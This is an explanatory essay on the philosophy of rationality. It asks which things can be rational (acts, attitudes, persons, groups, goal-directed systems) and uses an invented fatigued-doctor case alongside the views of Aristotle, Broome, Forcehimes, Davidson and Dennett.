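# What can be rational: acts, attitudes, persons and goal-directed systems

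## The things called rational and the standards they are held to

Rationality is, roughly, thinking and acting in accordance with good reasons. A belief is rational when the evidence supports it, and a choice is rational when it serves the chooser's ends. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists study rationality, and between them they describe people, beliefs, purchases, habits, committees and machines as rational or irrational. The thing described is the bearer of the description. Two people who argue over whether "it" was rational may not disagree if one is talking about what a person did and the other about the person.

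### The tired doctor

The verdicts can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A hospital doctor with a long record of careful diagnosis is in the fifteenth hour of a shift when she sees a patient with a cough and a fever. The patient's chest is clear and the blood test suggests a virus. Among patients with results like these, about one in ten has a bacterial infection. But three unrelated patients earlier that night had bacterial pneumonia, and with those cases fresh in her mind, the doctor becomes almost certain that this patient has it too. She prescribes an antibiotic. The patient does have a bacterial infection and recovers within days.

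Her belief was true, as some guesses are, but it was irrational. She had the blood test in front of her, and the illnesses of three strangers were almost no evidence about this patient.

The prescription is harder to judge. Given how sure the doctor was, withholding the drug would have been odd. But the results she had gave weak support for prescribing it, and the good outcome was luck, since she had no way of knowing that this patient was the exception. Her colleagues would still call her a rational person, and they could point to years of sound diagnoses.

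The hospital's management committee has made reducing diagnostic errors its main aim for the year. Its own audit shows that errors climb steeply after the twelfth hour of a shift. A rota of shorter shifts would cost no more, but the committee has kept the long ones. If a hospital can be rational or irrational, this one looks less rational than its doctor.

### What the word applies to

The literature contains long lists of things that can be rational. Gillespie (2023), in *Agent-centered epistemic rationality*, quotes one by the philosopher Harvey Siegel that includes strategies, plans, hopes, fears and votes alongside actions and beliefs. The philosopher John Broome, in *Rationality*, mentions conversations and traffic schemes. Most of the cases philosophers argue about fall under eight headings.

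| Bearer | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| An act | Prescribing the antibiotic |
| A single attitude | The belief that the infection is bacterial |
| A combination of attitudes | Being sure that the infection is bacterial, believing that she ought to treat any such infection with antibiotics, and intending to give none |
| A process of reasoning | The step from three earlier patients to this one |
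| A disposition | The doctor's habit of checking test results before she decides |
| A person | The doctor |
| A group | The management committee |
| A goal-directed system | An infusion pump that adjusts its own flow to hold a drug at a steady level in the blood |

An attitude is a mental state with content, such as a belief, desire, preference or intention. A disposition is a standing tendency to act or think in a particular way in certain circumstances. A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour is well explained by its tendency towards some outcome, whether or not it has a mind. Combinations of attitudes have their own row because each attitude can be unobjectionable even when the combination is not.

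### Having reason and using it well

The most famous statement about human rationality is that man is a rational animal. The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where it is part of an argument about the good life. Aristotle reasons that anything with a function does well by performing that function well, so he asks what the function of a human being is. He concludes that it is an active life of the part of the soul that has a rational principle, because humans share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with animals such as horses and oxen. He then compares a lyre-player with a good lyre-player. Both have the function of playing the lyre, and the good one plays it well.

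The comparison separates whether a creature has reason from whether it uses reason well. A fool is still a rational animal, just as a bad lyre-player is still a lyre-player. Aristotle makes a similar point about self-control. Someone who knows better but gives in to temptation has a rational principle, as the self-controlled person does. Aristotle praises that principle in both because it urges them towards the right objects, but in the person who gives in, desire does not obey it.

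The tradition that *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012) describes uses this capacity sense of "rational" to distinguish human beings from other animals, which on the traditional view have sensation and appetite but cannot think. In the evaluative sense, by contrast, "rational" is a term of praise, and its opposite is "irrational". *Rationality and higher-order intentionality* (2001) calls this sense "evaluative rationality" and links it to satisfying requirements such as avoiding inconsistent beliefs. Gillespie likewise ties it to what people praise and criticise, and distinguishes it from the capacity that Aristotle had in mind.

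A well-known experiment shows that people who have the capacity to reason can still use it poorly. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Rysiew (2008) reports in *Rationality Disputes* that 89% of undergraduates without statistical training and 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks a basic rule of probability. Rysiew adds that people can come to recognise and correct such errors. The experiment therefore counts against the participants' rationality in the evaluative sense, but not against their capacity to reason.

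The capacity sense is the older of the two. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome traces the adjective to 1398 and finds that for about two hundred years English speakers used it only of people, creatures, souls, minds and the like, to say that they had the faculty of reason. From 1598 the record shows writers also applying it to things without minds. *A Brief History of Rationality* gives a deliberately simplified account of how philosophers turned from the faculty of reason and its powers to the rules that a rational mind follows. This change makes older texts easy to misread. David Hume wrote that actions can be laudable or blameable but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. Many readers take him to mean that nobody ever has a reason to do one thing rather than another. *A Brief History of Rationality* defends a narrower reading, on which Hume meant that the faculty of reason, on its own,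 never favours or opposes an action.

Things that cannot be assessed as rational or irrational, such as the weather and digestion, are arational. The doctor's tiredness is also arational. It helped to cause an irrational belief, but tiredness is neither supported nor unsupported by evidence, and it makes no sense to call it a mistake. Her decision to stay on shift while tired, however, can be assessed. A thing can be open to assessment without being able to reason. A belief, for example, cannot think but can be irrational. Philosophers disagree about where assessment stops. Forcehimes (2025), in *A Theory of Assessability for Reasonableness*, ties the limit to what critical reasoning has the function of producing. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, discuss the beliefs of animals and young children, who may respond to evidence without being able to reflect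 on it.

### The standards

Theoretical rationality is rationality in belief, and the doctor fell short of it when she discounted the blood test. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Broome's example of a failure is someone who intends to visit Venice, believes that she will not get there without buying a ticket, and does not intend to buy one.

The kind of thing being assessed does not settle which standard of rationality applies to it. Rysiew warns against reserving the theoretical standard for beliefs and the instrumental one for acts, because people can also assess a belief by how well it serves goals that have nothing to do with truth. For example, a patient's unfounded confidence in her recovery might help her to recover. If it does, her belief meets the instrumental standard even though it fails the theoretical one.

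Structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together, regardless of what supports each of them. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons or evidence one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that they must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it. Anyone can see that these attitudes don't fit together without knowing anything else about the person. Whether medical school is a sensible plan for them is a question of substantive rationality, and answering it requires knowing what information they have about their chances, the costs and whether they would enjoy the work.

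Not everyone accepts both notions, and some who accept both think that one reduces to the other. Broome denies that the substantive standard captures any ordinary meaning of "rational". He imagines a driver who ought to turn left but firmly believes, on strong but misleading evidence, that she ought to turn right. He thinks no one outside philosophy would call it rational for her to turn left. The example works against the view that rationality means doing what all the facts favour. It has less force against the definition above, which mentions only the reasons and evidence a person has, because the driver's evidence favours turning right and she therefore meets both standards by doing so.

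A requirement of rationality is a rule that rationality lays down, such as not believing both a claim and its negation. Broome compares these requirements with those of law or convention and distinguishes them from preconditions. Being alive is necessary for being rational, but rationality does not require anyone to be alive in the way that the law requires people not to commit fraud. On his account, a person is fully rational if she satisfies every requirement she is under. She becomes more rational by satisfying further requirements while still meeting the ones she already met, or by satisfying a more important set. Because there is no exact scale of importance, some pairs of people, or of states of one person, have no definite ranking.

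Other standards are numerical. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose that an antibiotic, compared with no antibiotic, is worth 10 points to a patient with a bacterial infection and −2 points to a patient with a virus, because of side effects. The doctor's credence that the infection was bacterial was 0.9, while the test results supported a credence of 0.1.

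- At a credence of 0.9, the expected utility of prescribing is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8.
- At a credence of 0.1, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8.

Giving no antibiotic scores 0 with either credence. Prescribing one scores higher than that on the doctor's own credence, but lower on the credence her evidence supported. The act was harder to judge than the belief because the formula's answer depends on which credence is used.

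These formal standards overlap. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, errors in classical logic also violate probability theory, and probability is part of decision theory, the study of which options it is rational to choose. Someone who breaks a rule of logic will therefore often fail by several standards at once, and counting each failure as separate evidence against her would be a mistake.

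### Rational for someone, and rational in doing it

In a slightly different case, the blood test clearly points to bacteria and the doctor has read it, but she ignores it and still bases her belief on the three earlier patients. Believing in a bacterial infection is now rational for her because her evidence supports it, but she is not rational in believing it because the test result plays no part in why she does.

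Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, distinguish "propositional justification" from "doxastic justification". Gillespie draws the same distinction for rationality. A proposition is propositionally rational for a person when her evidence sufficiently supports it. Her belief in that proposition is doxastically rational when it is also appropriately connected to that evidence.

Wedgwood argues in *Doxastic Rationality* that an appropriate connection requires more than basing a belief on good evidence. He uses an example from the philosopher John Turri, in which a thinker infers *q* from the premises *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Her evidence entails her conclusion, and she drew the conclusion from that evidence. But she has an insane disposition to infer any conclusion from any pair of premises, and this one happened to follow. Wedgwood concludes that it must be no accident that the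 thinker believes something that it is rational for her to believe, and he explains this by the disposition behind her belief. He compares the case to Aristotle's treatment of justice, in which a schemer whose wicked plan happens to require a just act does what is just without acting justly.

Wedgwood applies the distinction to credences, intentions and decisions as well as beliefs, and he treats both sides as matters of degree. The distinction also applies to acts. If the test had pointed to bacteria, the prescription would have been the right choice, but the doctor would still have made it badly.

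### When one thing is rational because another is

A city plan has no mind, so if people call it rational, they must do so because of how it relates to people who have minds. Rationality is derivative in this way when a thing counts as rational or irrational because of how it relates to the rationality of something else. Aristotle similarly says that some things are good in themselves and others are good in a secondary sense, because they produce or preserve the first kind.

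Broome holds that everything other than a person is rational only derivatively. An attitude is irrational, on his account, if the person would be more rational without it. An act is irrational if the attitude that goes with it is irrational, and every act has such an attitude because nobody can act without being in some particular state of mind. The rationality of conversations and traffic schemes depends on people more remotely. Broome's account of the exact relation varies between works. In *Reasons and rationality* he calls an act rational if the person would be no less rational for doing it, while in *Practical reason* he allows that calling an action rational may mean only that it is evidence of the agent's rationality.

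Surprisingly, the tired doctor's intention to prescribe is rational on Broome's account, and so, as a result, is the prescription. Broome thinks that rationality requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do, and the doctor, sure of her diagnosis, believed that she ought to prescribe. If everything else in her mind had stayed the same, dropping the intention would have made her less rational. Siegel's view, as Gillespie quotes it, counts against the prescription, because it holds that an action is rational exactly to the extent that reasons support it, and the test results did not support this one.

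Rysiew describes an order of explanation, common in epistemology, that reverses Broome's. It starts with rational processes, which are proper means of pursuing truth. Rational beliefs are those that such processes form or support, and rational agents are people whose beliefs typically come about in that way. Since an agent's beliefs need only typically come about in that way, the doctor can be a rational agent with an irrational belief. Philosophers still disagree about whether to explain the rationality of persons or of attitudes first.

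A plan can be judged by a standard derived from rational persons without sharing the verdict on its actual designers. Broome's test for a city plan is whether rational people could have designed it. Suppose a quarrelsome and muddled committee draws up a sensible street grid. The plan passes the test, even though its designers were irrational when they drew it.

### Reaching a verdict

We can keep these matters apart by asking four questions in order: what is being called rational or irrational, whether it can be either, which standard applies, and whether the verdict carries over to anything else. Suppose a relative of the patient hears about the long shifts and complains that "the hospital behaved irrationally".

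The complaint might be about the prescription, the doctor or the rota. Suppose the relative is criticising the committee as a body for deciding to keep the rota. For that criticism to apply, the committee must be able to have aims and beliefs of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether groups can. If it can, the instrumental standard is the obvious one to apply, because the committee had adopted an aim, had evidence about how to pursue it, and passed over a means that cost nothing extra. A substantive verdict would require more information, such as whether shorter shifts lead to more handovers between doctors and whether patients are harmed during those handovers.

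Even if we were sure the committee was irrational, we would still know little about whether the people involved were. One member may have argued for the shorter rota and lost the vote. The long shift helps to explain the doctor's mistake and may excuse it, but her belief about the infection still conflicted with the blood test.

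## Deciding whether a thing can be rational or irrational at all

A careless belief is irrational, but a sneeze or a falling rock is not. The rock is easy to explain because it has no mind, but the sneeze is harder. Someone who sneezes at the quietest moment of a concert has a mind and may have had an excellent reason to stay silent, yet nobody would call the sneeze irrational. Even behaviour that people usually assess can be arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Forcehimes gives the example of a friend whose brain tumour makes her wash her hands. Washing one's hands is normally sensible or pointless, but this friend's reasons have nothing to do with why she does it.

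Philosophers have two main ways of deciding whether something can be rational or irrational. Some count a belief or an act as open to rational assessment only if it has the right kind of cause. Others start from what it takes to have beliefs and desires, and argue that a creature with no rationality could not have any. They all exclude rocks and sneezes, but they disagree about animals, small children and thermostats.

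### Looking at causes

Forcehimes holds that whether something can be assessed depends only on what actually caused it or keeps it in place. He argues from an example in which a driver thinks about crash videos and her car's warning signs, concludes that a seatbelt would help in a crash, and fastens hers. Without her knowledge, the car's safety system is scanning her brain. If it had not detected the activity that always comes before this belief, it would have made her form the belief and fasten the belt. Because she reached the conclusion on her own, the system did not intervene, and her belief and act can be assessed just as they could be in an ordinary car.

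The case counts against a view that Forcehimes draws from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On that view, a belief can be assessed if it is sensitive to the person's judgment, meaning that she would hold it if she judged that there was enough reason to, and would not if she judged that there was enough reason not to. This explains well why the sneeze is arational, since people sneeze whatever they judge about the merits of sneezing. But the driver would have ended up with her belief whatever she judged, so the view wrongly classes it as arational too.

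A defender could reply that what matters is how the driver would have thought without interference. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take roughly this approach to moral responsibility. They consider what the mechanism that actually produced an act would do in other circumstances. In the version that Forcehimes adapts, the mechanism must regularly recognise sufficient reasons across a suitably wide range of possible situations, and must lead the person to respond to them in some of these. The driver's ordinary deliberation does this, so the safety system is no problem for the view.

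Forcehimes rejects it because he thinks being open to assessment is all or nothing, like having three dimensions and unlike being red, which shades into orange. A growing child gains control over her actions gradually, but he finds it baffling to say that one of her beliefs gradually becomes more open to assessment. A sharp boundary requires a factor that is all or nothing or has a non-arbitrary cut-off, and "a suitably wide range" meets neither condition. Suppose that a mechanism qualifies if it responds to reasons in a hundred possible situations but not if it responds in ninety-nine. Any explanation of why a hundred is enough would work equally well for ninety-nine.

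He makes the same objection to a view he attributes to Michael Smith, Ralph Wedgwood and Douglas Portmore. On this view, an attitude can be assessed if the person has certain rational capacities, meaning that she would recognise the considerations for and against the attitude and respond to them appropriately in a suitably wide range of circumstances.

Forcehimes's remaining constraint comes from his view that the attitudes and actions of cognitively unsophisticated animals are arational. Whatever makes a thing assessable as rational or irrational must therefore be missing in these animals. This excludes the proposal that behaviour is assessable whenever an agent's thoughts guide it in ways that make sense, since animals often behave intelligently in that way.

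Forcehimes turns to cases of manipulation to find a factor that meets all three constraints. Suppose a neurologist implants a device that directly causes a man to believe that he ought to lock out his roommate, and the man does so. The belief is sophisticated, but neither it nor the act can be assessed as rational or irrational. Forcehimes thinks that a complete and harmonious set of implanted attitudes would be arational too, so the explanation can't be that the belief clashes with the rest of the man's mind. Now suppose that an oracle instead overwhelms the man with accurate warnings about the roommate and all the evidence for them. If the man reasons from this testimony to the conclusion that he should lock the roommate out, the belief and the act can be assessed, because the oracle, unlike the devices, did not bypass his reasoning.

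But animals and small children also make inferences, so Forcehimes needs a particular kind of reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Tyler Burge's term "critical reasoning" for reasoning in which the thinker recognises that one thing supports another. He holds that reasoning either involves thoughts about support or does not, which gives him the sharp break he wants.

On this account, many ordinary beliefs are arational at first, because people form beliefs about what they see automatically, without reasoning. These beliefs can become assessable as rational or irrational later, once critical reasoning sustains them. Forcehimes compares this to a shopping mall that lets everyone in and then has security guards remove undesirable visitors. Actions can't become assessable later in this way. Someone who recoils from a face at the window cannot later sustain that recoil by reasoning, because it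 is already over. If she stays pressed against her chair, she is doing something new. Acts that people do out of emotion, for no further reason, are harder to classify.

### Why reasoning would matter

Being caused by critical reasoning is not enough to make something assessable as rational or irrational. Hard thinking can cause a headache, and headaches are arational. It can also lead to the right belief in the wrong way, by accident. Forcehimes describes someone trying to work out where their keys are. The evidence points to the sofa, but before they can put it together, the effort makes them dizzy and they fall, and from the floor they see the keys.

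The functions of body parts raise the same two problems. A heart pumps and thumps, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts. Zebras have stripes because stripes deter tsetse flies. If a passer-by got dizzy looking at the stripes and fell on a heap of flies, the stripes would have kept flies off the zebra, but only by a fluke. Forcehimes therefore defines a trait's effect as functional if and only if selection favoured the trait because it caused effects of this kind by a certain mechanism, and the trait caused this particular effect by that mechanism.

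He then argues that critical reasoning has the function of enabling people to back up what they think and do. People who can give their reasons can persuade others, including distrustful strangers who might otherwise harm them, and can remind themselves later why they made a plan. They can also settle disagreements without violence or fraud, which helps them cooperate. He thinks these benefits make it likely that natural selection favoured this kind of reasoning.

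The last step is the general principle that we can assess a thing's functional effects by the standards that go with its function. If an animal's skin has the function of blending into the background, we can ask how well it blends in. Likewise, we can assess the functional effects of critical reasoning by the standards of reason. So Forcehimes concludes that a thing can be reasonable or unreasonable if and only if it is a functional effect of critical reasoning, and that this is why it can be.

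Forcehimes offers the evolutionary story tentatively, and the argument needs only the claim that critical reasoning has some function. But the choice of function affects which standards follow. If backing up a belief means persuading people, a skilled advocate for a baseless theory does it very well, and her belief should count as reasonable. If it means giving good evidence, the argument assumes the standards of reason instead of deriving them from biology. Forcehimes leaves open exactly how performing the function well is linked to being reasonable.

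Tying the boundary to history also has a strange consequence for Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person who comes into existence by chance. If function depends only on past selection, his reasoning has no function, however carefully he thinks, so none of his conclusions can be assessed as rational or irrational. Forcehimes is open to a broader theory on which Swampman's reasoning could acquire a function over time.

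The theory might also make every action arational. If critical reasoning involves only beliefs, and beliefs cannot produce a desire unless another desire is already present, then reasoning alone can never cause anyone to act. Forcehimes replies with the example of a climber who is about to post a proud card from Everest. The climber reflects that modern equipment has made the climb easy and that thousands have done it before her. Her pride gives way to regret, and she throws the card away. Her new beliefs about the worth of the climb seem to have changed her motivation. The example makes the objection less pressing but does not settle it, because a critic could say that she already wanted to do worthwhile things.

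### How sharp the boundary is

Forcehimes's only objection to explaining assessability by reasons-responsive mechanisms or rational capacities relies on the claim that the boundary is sharp. His evidence is that "partly assessable" sounds like a mistake. But a property that nobody has partly can still have borderline cases. Nobody is partly pregnant, for example, yet there is no exact instant at which pregnancy begins. If assessability is like that, a factor that comes in degrees could explain it without picking out an exact point.

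His own theory may also have borderline cases. A doctor's belief can rest partly on critical reasoning and partly on habit. If any contribution from reasoning is enough, a belief that rests almost entirely on habit counts as assessable. If more is needed, we again have to decide where to put the cut-off. The line between thoughts about support and other thoughts is also uncertain. Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, describes an unreflective way of taking premises to support a conclusion. A creature that does this is not reasoning blindly, but it is not thinking about evidence as such either.

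The theory's biggest problem is how it treats careless beliefs. If an adult could have reasoned her way to a belief but holds it out of wishful thinking instead, Forcehimes counts it as arational, a result he finds plausible. The tired doctor's belief would also be arational if the three earlier cases simply made pneumonia feel likely. It would be irrational only if she had taken those cases as evidence, or had later sustained the belief by reasoning. Yet failing to think is one of the most common things people criticise as irrational. The rational capacities view handles her case better, since she was able to weigh the blood test and did not. That view's boundary is blurred, but this seems a less serious problem than failing to count careless beliefs as irrational.

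### Rationality as a condition of having attitudes

The opposite approach, which Müller calls Constitutivism in *Minimal Rationality*, holds that a mental state counts as a belief, desire or other attitude only if it satisfies certain requirements of rationality. On this view, no attitude is wholly outside rational assessment.

Donald Davidson reached his version by studying belief from the position of a "radical interpreter", who has to make sense of a speaker from scratch, as *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains. Suppose a stranger utters a certain word whenever it starts to rain. An interpreter can guess that the word means "rain" only by assuming that the stranger notices the rain and believes that it is raining. Without that assumption, the word could mean anything. The interpreter must also assume that the stranger's beliefs broadly fit together, because otherwise evidence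 about one would reveal nothing about the others. Davidson concluded that attributing beliefs correctly requires norms of coherence and rationality.

However, an assumption that an interpreter needs might still be false. Davidson rules this out by holding that there is nothing more to what a speaker believes than a fully informed interpreter could discover. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states that might exist even if no interpreter could find them will reject that step and need not accept his conclusion.

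Daniel Dennett's account is based on prediction, whereas Davidson's is based on interpretation. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes several ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what serves those desires in the light of those beliefs. Anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail is an intentional system, and Dennett thinks that to be a believer is simply to be such a system.

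Dennett excludes a lectern, although it seems to meet this test too easily. One could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But the method adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing. For people, the method reveals patterns that physics alone would miss. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order shares. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

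This account does not depend on how a system works inside. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) retells an example of two robots that behave just like a woman called Mary. One copies her internal processes, while the other produces the same behaviour by a different computational method. From the intentional stance, Mary and both robots have the same beliefs. Forcehimes, however, would have to know how each belief came about before saying whether it could be assessed as rational or irrational. This difference between the accounts also affects the dispute over whether language models have beliefs and goals.

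Critics object that Constitutivism leaves too little room for irrationality. An interpreter who insists on finding people rational could explain away the usual ranking in the Linda experiment by deciding that the participants took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Some may have done so, but if the interpreter can always reinterpret people's answers this way, no experiment could show that anyone had reasoned badly. Stich criticizes Dennett's account for an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and proposes a "derationalized" version of it.

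Dennett allows for failures of rationality. The interpreter starts from the ideal of perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". But he says that when people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. For example, a man might tell everyone that his cough is nothing while quietly putting his affairs in order. We would like to call him irrational for believing both that he is well and that he is dying. But if there is no fact about whether he believes either, there are no definite beliefs to call irrational. The account is therefore least helpful with some of the clearest examples of irrationality.

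A weaker version of Constitutivism avoids much of this trouble. Müller discusses Ronald de Sousa's principle of minimal rationality, on which an attitude must be rational under at least one true description. Someone who wants a thing that is bad for her must still see it as good in some way. Her desire makes sense on its own but may be irrational given her other desires. Müller distinguishes two readings of this minimum. On the structural reading, attitudes must avoid certain kinds of incoherence, so nobody can believe an outright contradiction. On the other reading, which Müller thinks fits de Sousa's principle better, attitudes must respond to reasons. Fear of a dog, for example, makes sense only if something about the dog, such as its aggressive behaviour, explains the fear. Both readings still allow people to be irrational in many ways, because the minimum is easy to meet.

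### A thermostat, a bird and a child

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat switches off the boiler because it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He grants that this "belief" is very thin, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. If engineers gave the thermostat more ways to detect cold and respond to it, it would become harder to interpret its states as being about anything except heating a room. He finds "no magic moment" at which such a device would begin to represent the world.

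It is hard to see how the thermostat could be irrational, though. If a lamp warms its sensor and it leaves a cold room unheated, then on the intentional stance it has a false belief and responds sensibly to that belief. If its switch jams, we go back to the design or physical stance and call it broken. Forcehimes can explain why "broken" is the right word, since an artefact can do its job well or badly, but its effects are not produced by critical reasoning. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a different test, the unity condition, on which talk of beliefs and desires is worthwhile when it unifies behaviour that no single physical explanation covers. The thermostat appears to fail this test, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

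A foraging bird does better on that test, because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues. Suppose it finds a feeder empty on several visits and starts going to another one. Dennett would say that it wants food and has learned that the first feeder is empty. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, so for him there is nothing to assess. Forcehimes can agree that the bird has a belief, but he counts it as arational because the bird does not recognise its visits as evidence.

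Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argue that animals, too, can form beliefs rationally. Their conclusion threatens Forcehimes's argument as well as the verdict about birds, because he uses the arationality of animals as a premise. Without that premise, his manipulation cases show at most that an attitude must come from some kind of reasoning to be rational or irrational, and an animal's simpler inferences might be enough. There would still be a sharp line between attitudes that come from reasoning of any kind and attitudes that do not. His argument therefore gives little help to someone who is already unsure whether animals can be rational.

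Suppose a small child believes that there are biscuits in a tin because she heard it rattle. Her father believes the same thing for the same reason, but he recognises the rattle as evidence. Forcehimes says that only the father's belief can be assessed as rational or irrational. He can still allow for gradual development, because a growing child may reach more and more of her beliefs by critical reasoning, even if each belief is either assessable or not. The difficult cases come when she begins to say "because it rattled". At first she may only be copying adults, and there may be no exact day on which she starts to mean it. Davidson's approach has a similar difficulty, since children learn to talk gradually. For Dennett, the child already has beliefs, which become richer as her connections to the world multiply, so there is no threshold to find.

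### Why disciplines disagree about animals

Some of the disagreement about whether animals can be rational comes from different uses of the word. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings of "rationality". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a belief or choice came from reasoning, economists mean that choices are consistent, and biologists mean that behaviour promotes fitness (success in surviving and reproducing).

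| Meaning | What it describes | What would show it in a foraging bird |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned process | How a belief or choice comes about | Evidence that the bird inferred where the food was |
| Consistent choice | The pattern across many choices | If it prefers patch A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C |
| Fitness | The effect on survival and reproduction | Its way of foraging leaves it more offspring than the alternatives would |

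A bird can be rational in one of these senses and not in another. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, report that Kacelnik and two colleagues showed that following economists' consistency rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They describe animals that sensibly try options that bring in less energy in the short term. An animal that never did this might not find out that a poor patch had improved. Conversely, a bird that always preferred less food to more would be consistent but would starve.

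Bateson (2010) notes that people apply "rationality" both to the mechanism of choice and to its outcome. Ethologists and comparative psychologists mainly study the mechanisms, while behavioural ecologists study how the choices affect the animal's fitness. An ecologist who calls the bird's foraging rational and a philosopher who calls it arational may therefore both be right. Even reflexes can be rational in the sense of promoting fitness. Melis gives the eye-blink as an example in the handout *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?*, and a sneeze that clears the airway would also qualify. Calling that sneeze rational in this sense does not contradict the earlier claim that nobody can assess it for reasonableness.

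Forcehimes's dispute with Melis and Monsó remains after this clarification, because both sides are asking how animals come to have their beliefs. Behaviour alone may not settle that question. Suppose a bird knows there is food under one of two cups, sees that the first is empty and goes straight to the second. It may have inferred that the food must be there, but a bird that had merely learned to avoid empty cups would do the same.

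## Judging beliefs, intentions and their combinations

A belief or an intention meets the substantive standard if the person's reasons or evidence support it, and the structural standard if it fits with her other attitudes. The tired doctor's belief about the infection fails the substantive standard but may meet the structural one, since she could have been confident, wrongly, that the three earlier cases outweighed the blood test.

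The two checks can rank people in opposite orders. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, imagine two brothers who each believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tim also believes that he can fly. Tom has tried to fly several times and believes that he can't. Tim does worse on support, because two of his beliefs go against his evidence and only one of Tom's does. But Tim's beliefs fit together, whereas Tom's belief that he can't fly, though the most sensible one he has, conflicts with his other two and so gives us another reason to call him irrational.

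### Where the incoherence lies

Any two of Tom's three beliefs could be true together, so the incoherence comes only from holding all three. People can therefore agree that a combination is incoherent while disagreeing about which part is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. An anarcho-capitalist and a left-liberal would tell him to drop different beliefs, but both can see that his beliefs conflict.

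Broome suggests that belief in a single proposition of the form "*p* and not-*p*" is an exception. Someone who believes *p* and separately believes not-*p* could become coherent by giving up either belief, but someone who believes the conjunction has one belief that is incoherent by itself and can become coherent only by giving it up.

Reasons can also support each of two attitudes without supporting the combination. A person might have adequate reasons to intend to go to a job interview tomorrow, and adequate reasons to intend to wear swimming shorts tomorrow, but not adequate reasons to intend both. So it would be a mistake to use one check only for single attitudes and the other only for combinations.

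Not every inconsistency is irrational, either. Broome points out that anyone who isn't very complacent believes some of her beliefs are false. That belief and all her others cannot be true together, but he thinks it would be too demanding to call her irrational for this. A good doctor can stand by each diagnosis she made this year and still be sure she got at least one wrong. A flat contradiction between two beliefs is therefore much better evidence of irrationality than an inconsistency spread over hundreds of beliefs.

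### Intending the means

Intentions have to fit with beliefs as well as with one another. Broome's instrumental requirement covers means and ends. Rationality requires of a person that, if the following three conditions hold at some moment, she intends the means at that moment:

1. She intends the end.
2. She believes that if the means did not come about, the end would not come about because of that.
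3. She believes that if she did not then intend the means, it would not come about because of that.

The traveller breaks this requirement if he intends to visit Venice, believes that he needs a ticket and that buying one is up to him, but does not intend to buy one.

The second condition requires less than a belief that the means is strictly necessary. The traveller may know that he could hide in a luggage van, but he still meets the condition if he believes that without a ticket he would in fact stay at home. Broome words it this way because people rarely think that a particular means is the only possible one. Because of the third condition, people who can leave the means to someone else need not intend it. For example, the traveller need not intend that anyone buy the ticket if his employer will buy it whatever the traveller does.

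### Intending what one believes one ought to do

Broome calls his other main practical requirement enkrasia. Its opposite, akrasia, is failing to intend what one believes one ought to do. Slightly simplified, the requirement is that a person intends to do something if, at that same moment:

1. She believes that she herself ought to do it.
2. She believes that if she then intended to do it, she would do it because of that.
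3. She believes that if she did not then intend to do it, she would not do it because of that.

If the doctor believes that she ought to give an antibiotic, and that the patient will get one if and only if she decides to give it, she is akratic if she does not intend to give it. The first condition includes the word "herself" because a doctor might believe that whoever is on call ought to go to the ward, but stay where she is because she has forgotten that she is on call, and this would not make her akratic. The other two conditions again limit the requirement to what is up to the person. Someone who believes that she ought to be asleep by now, but knows that intending to sleep will not help, can meet the requirement without intending to sleep.

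Broome thinks enkrasia is central because it makes conclusions about what one ought to do affect what one intends. He admits that its status is controversial, perhaps because obeying it can take a difficult act of will, while avoiding contradictory beliefs usually doesn't. He allows that someone who breaks it, as Huckleberry Finn does when he doesn't turn in an escaped slave, might be more rational overall for doing so.

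### Which attitude has to change

An akratic person could become coherent by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Philosophers disagree about whether enkrasia leaves both options open, and the answer depends on how they word it:

- **Narrow scope:** If she believes that she ought to do something, then rationality requires her to intend to do it.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if she believes that she ought to do something, she intends to do it.

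The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, her belief is enough for rationality to require her to intend to kill everyone. On the wide reading it is not enough, because she can also comply by giving up the belief. Broome's formulas for enkrasia and the instrumental requirement have wide scope.

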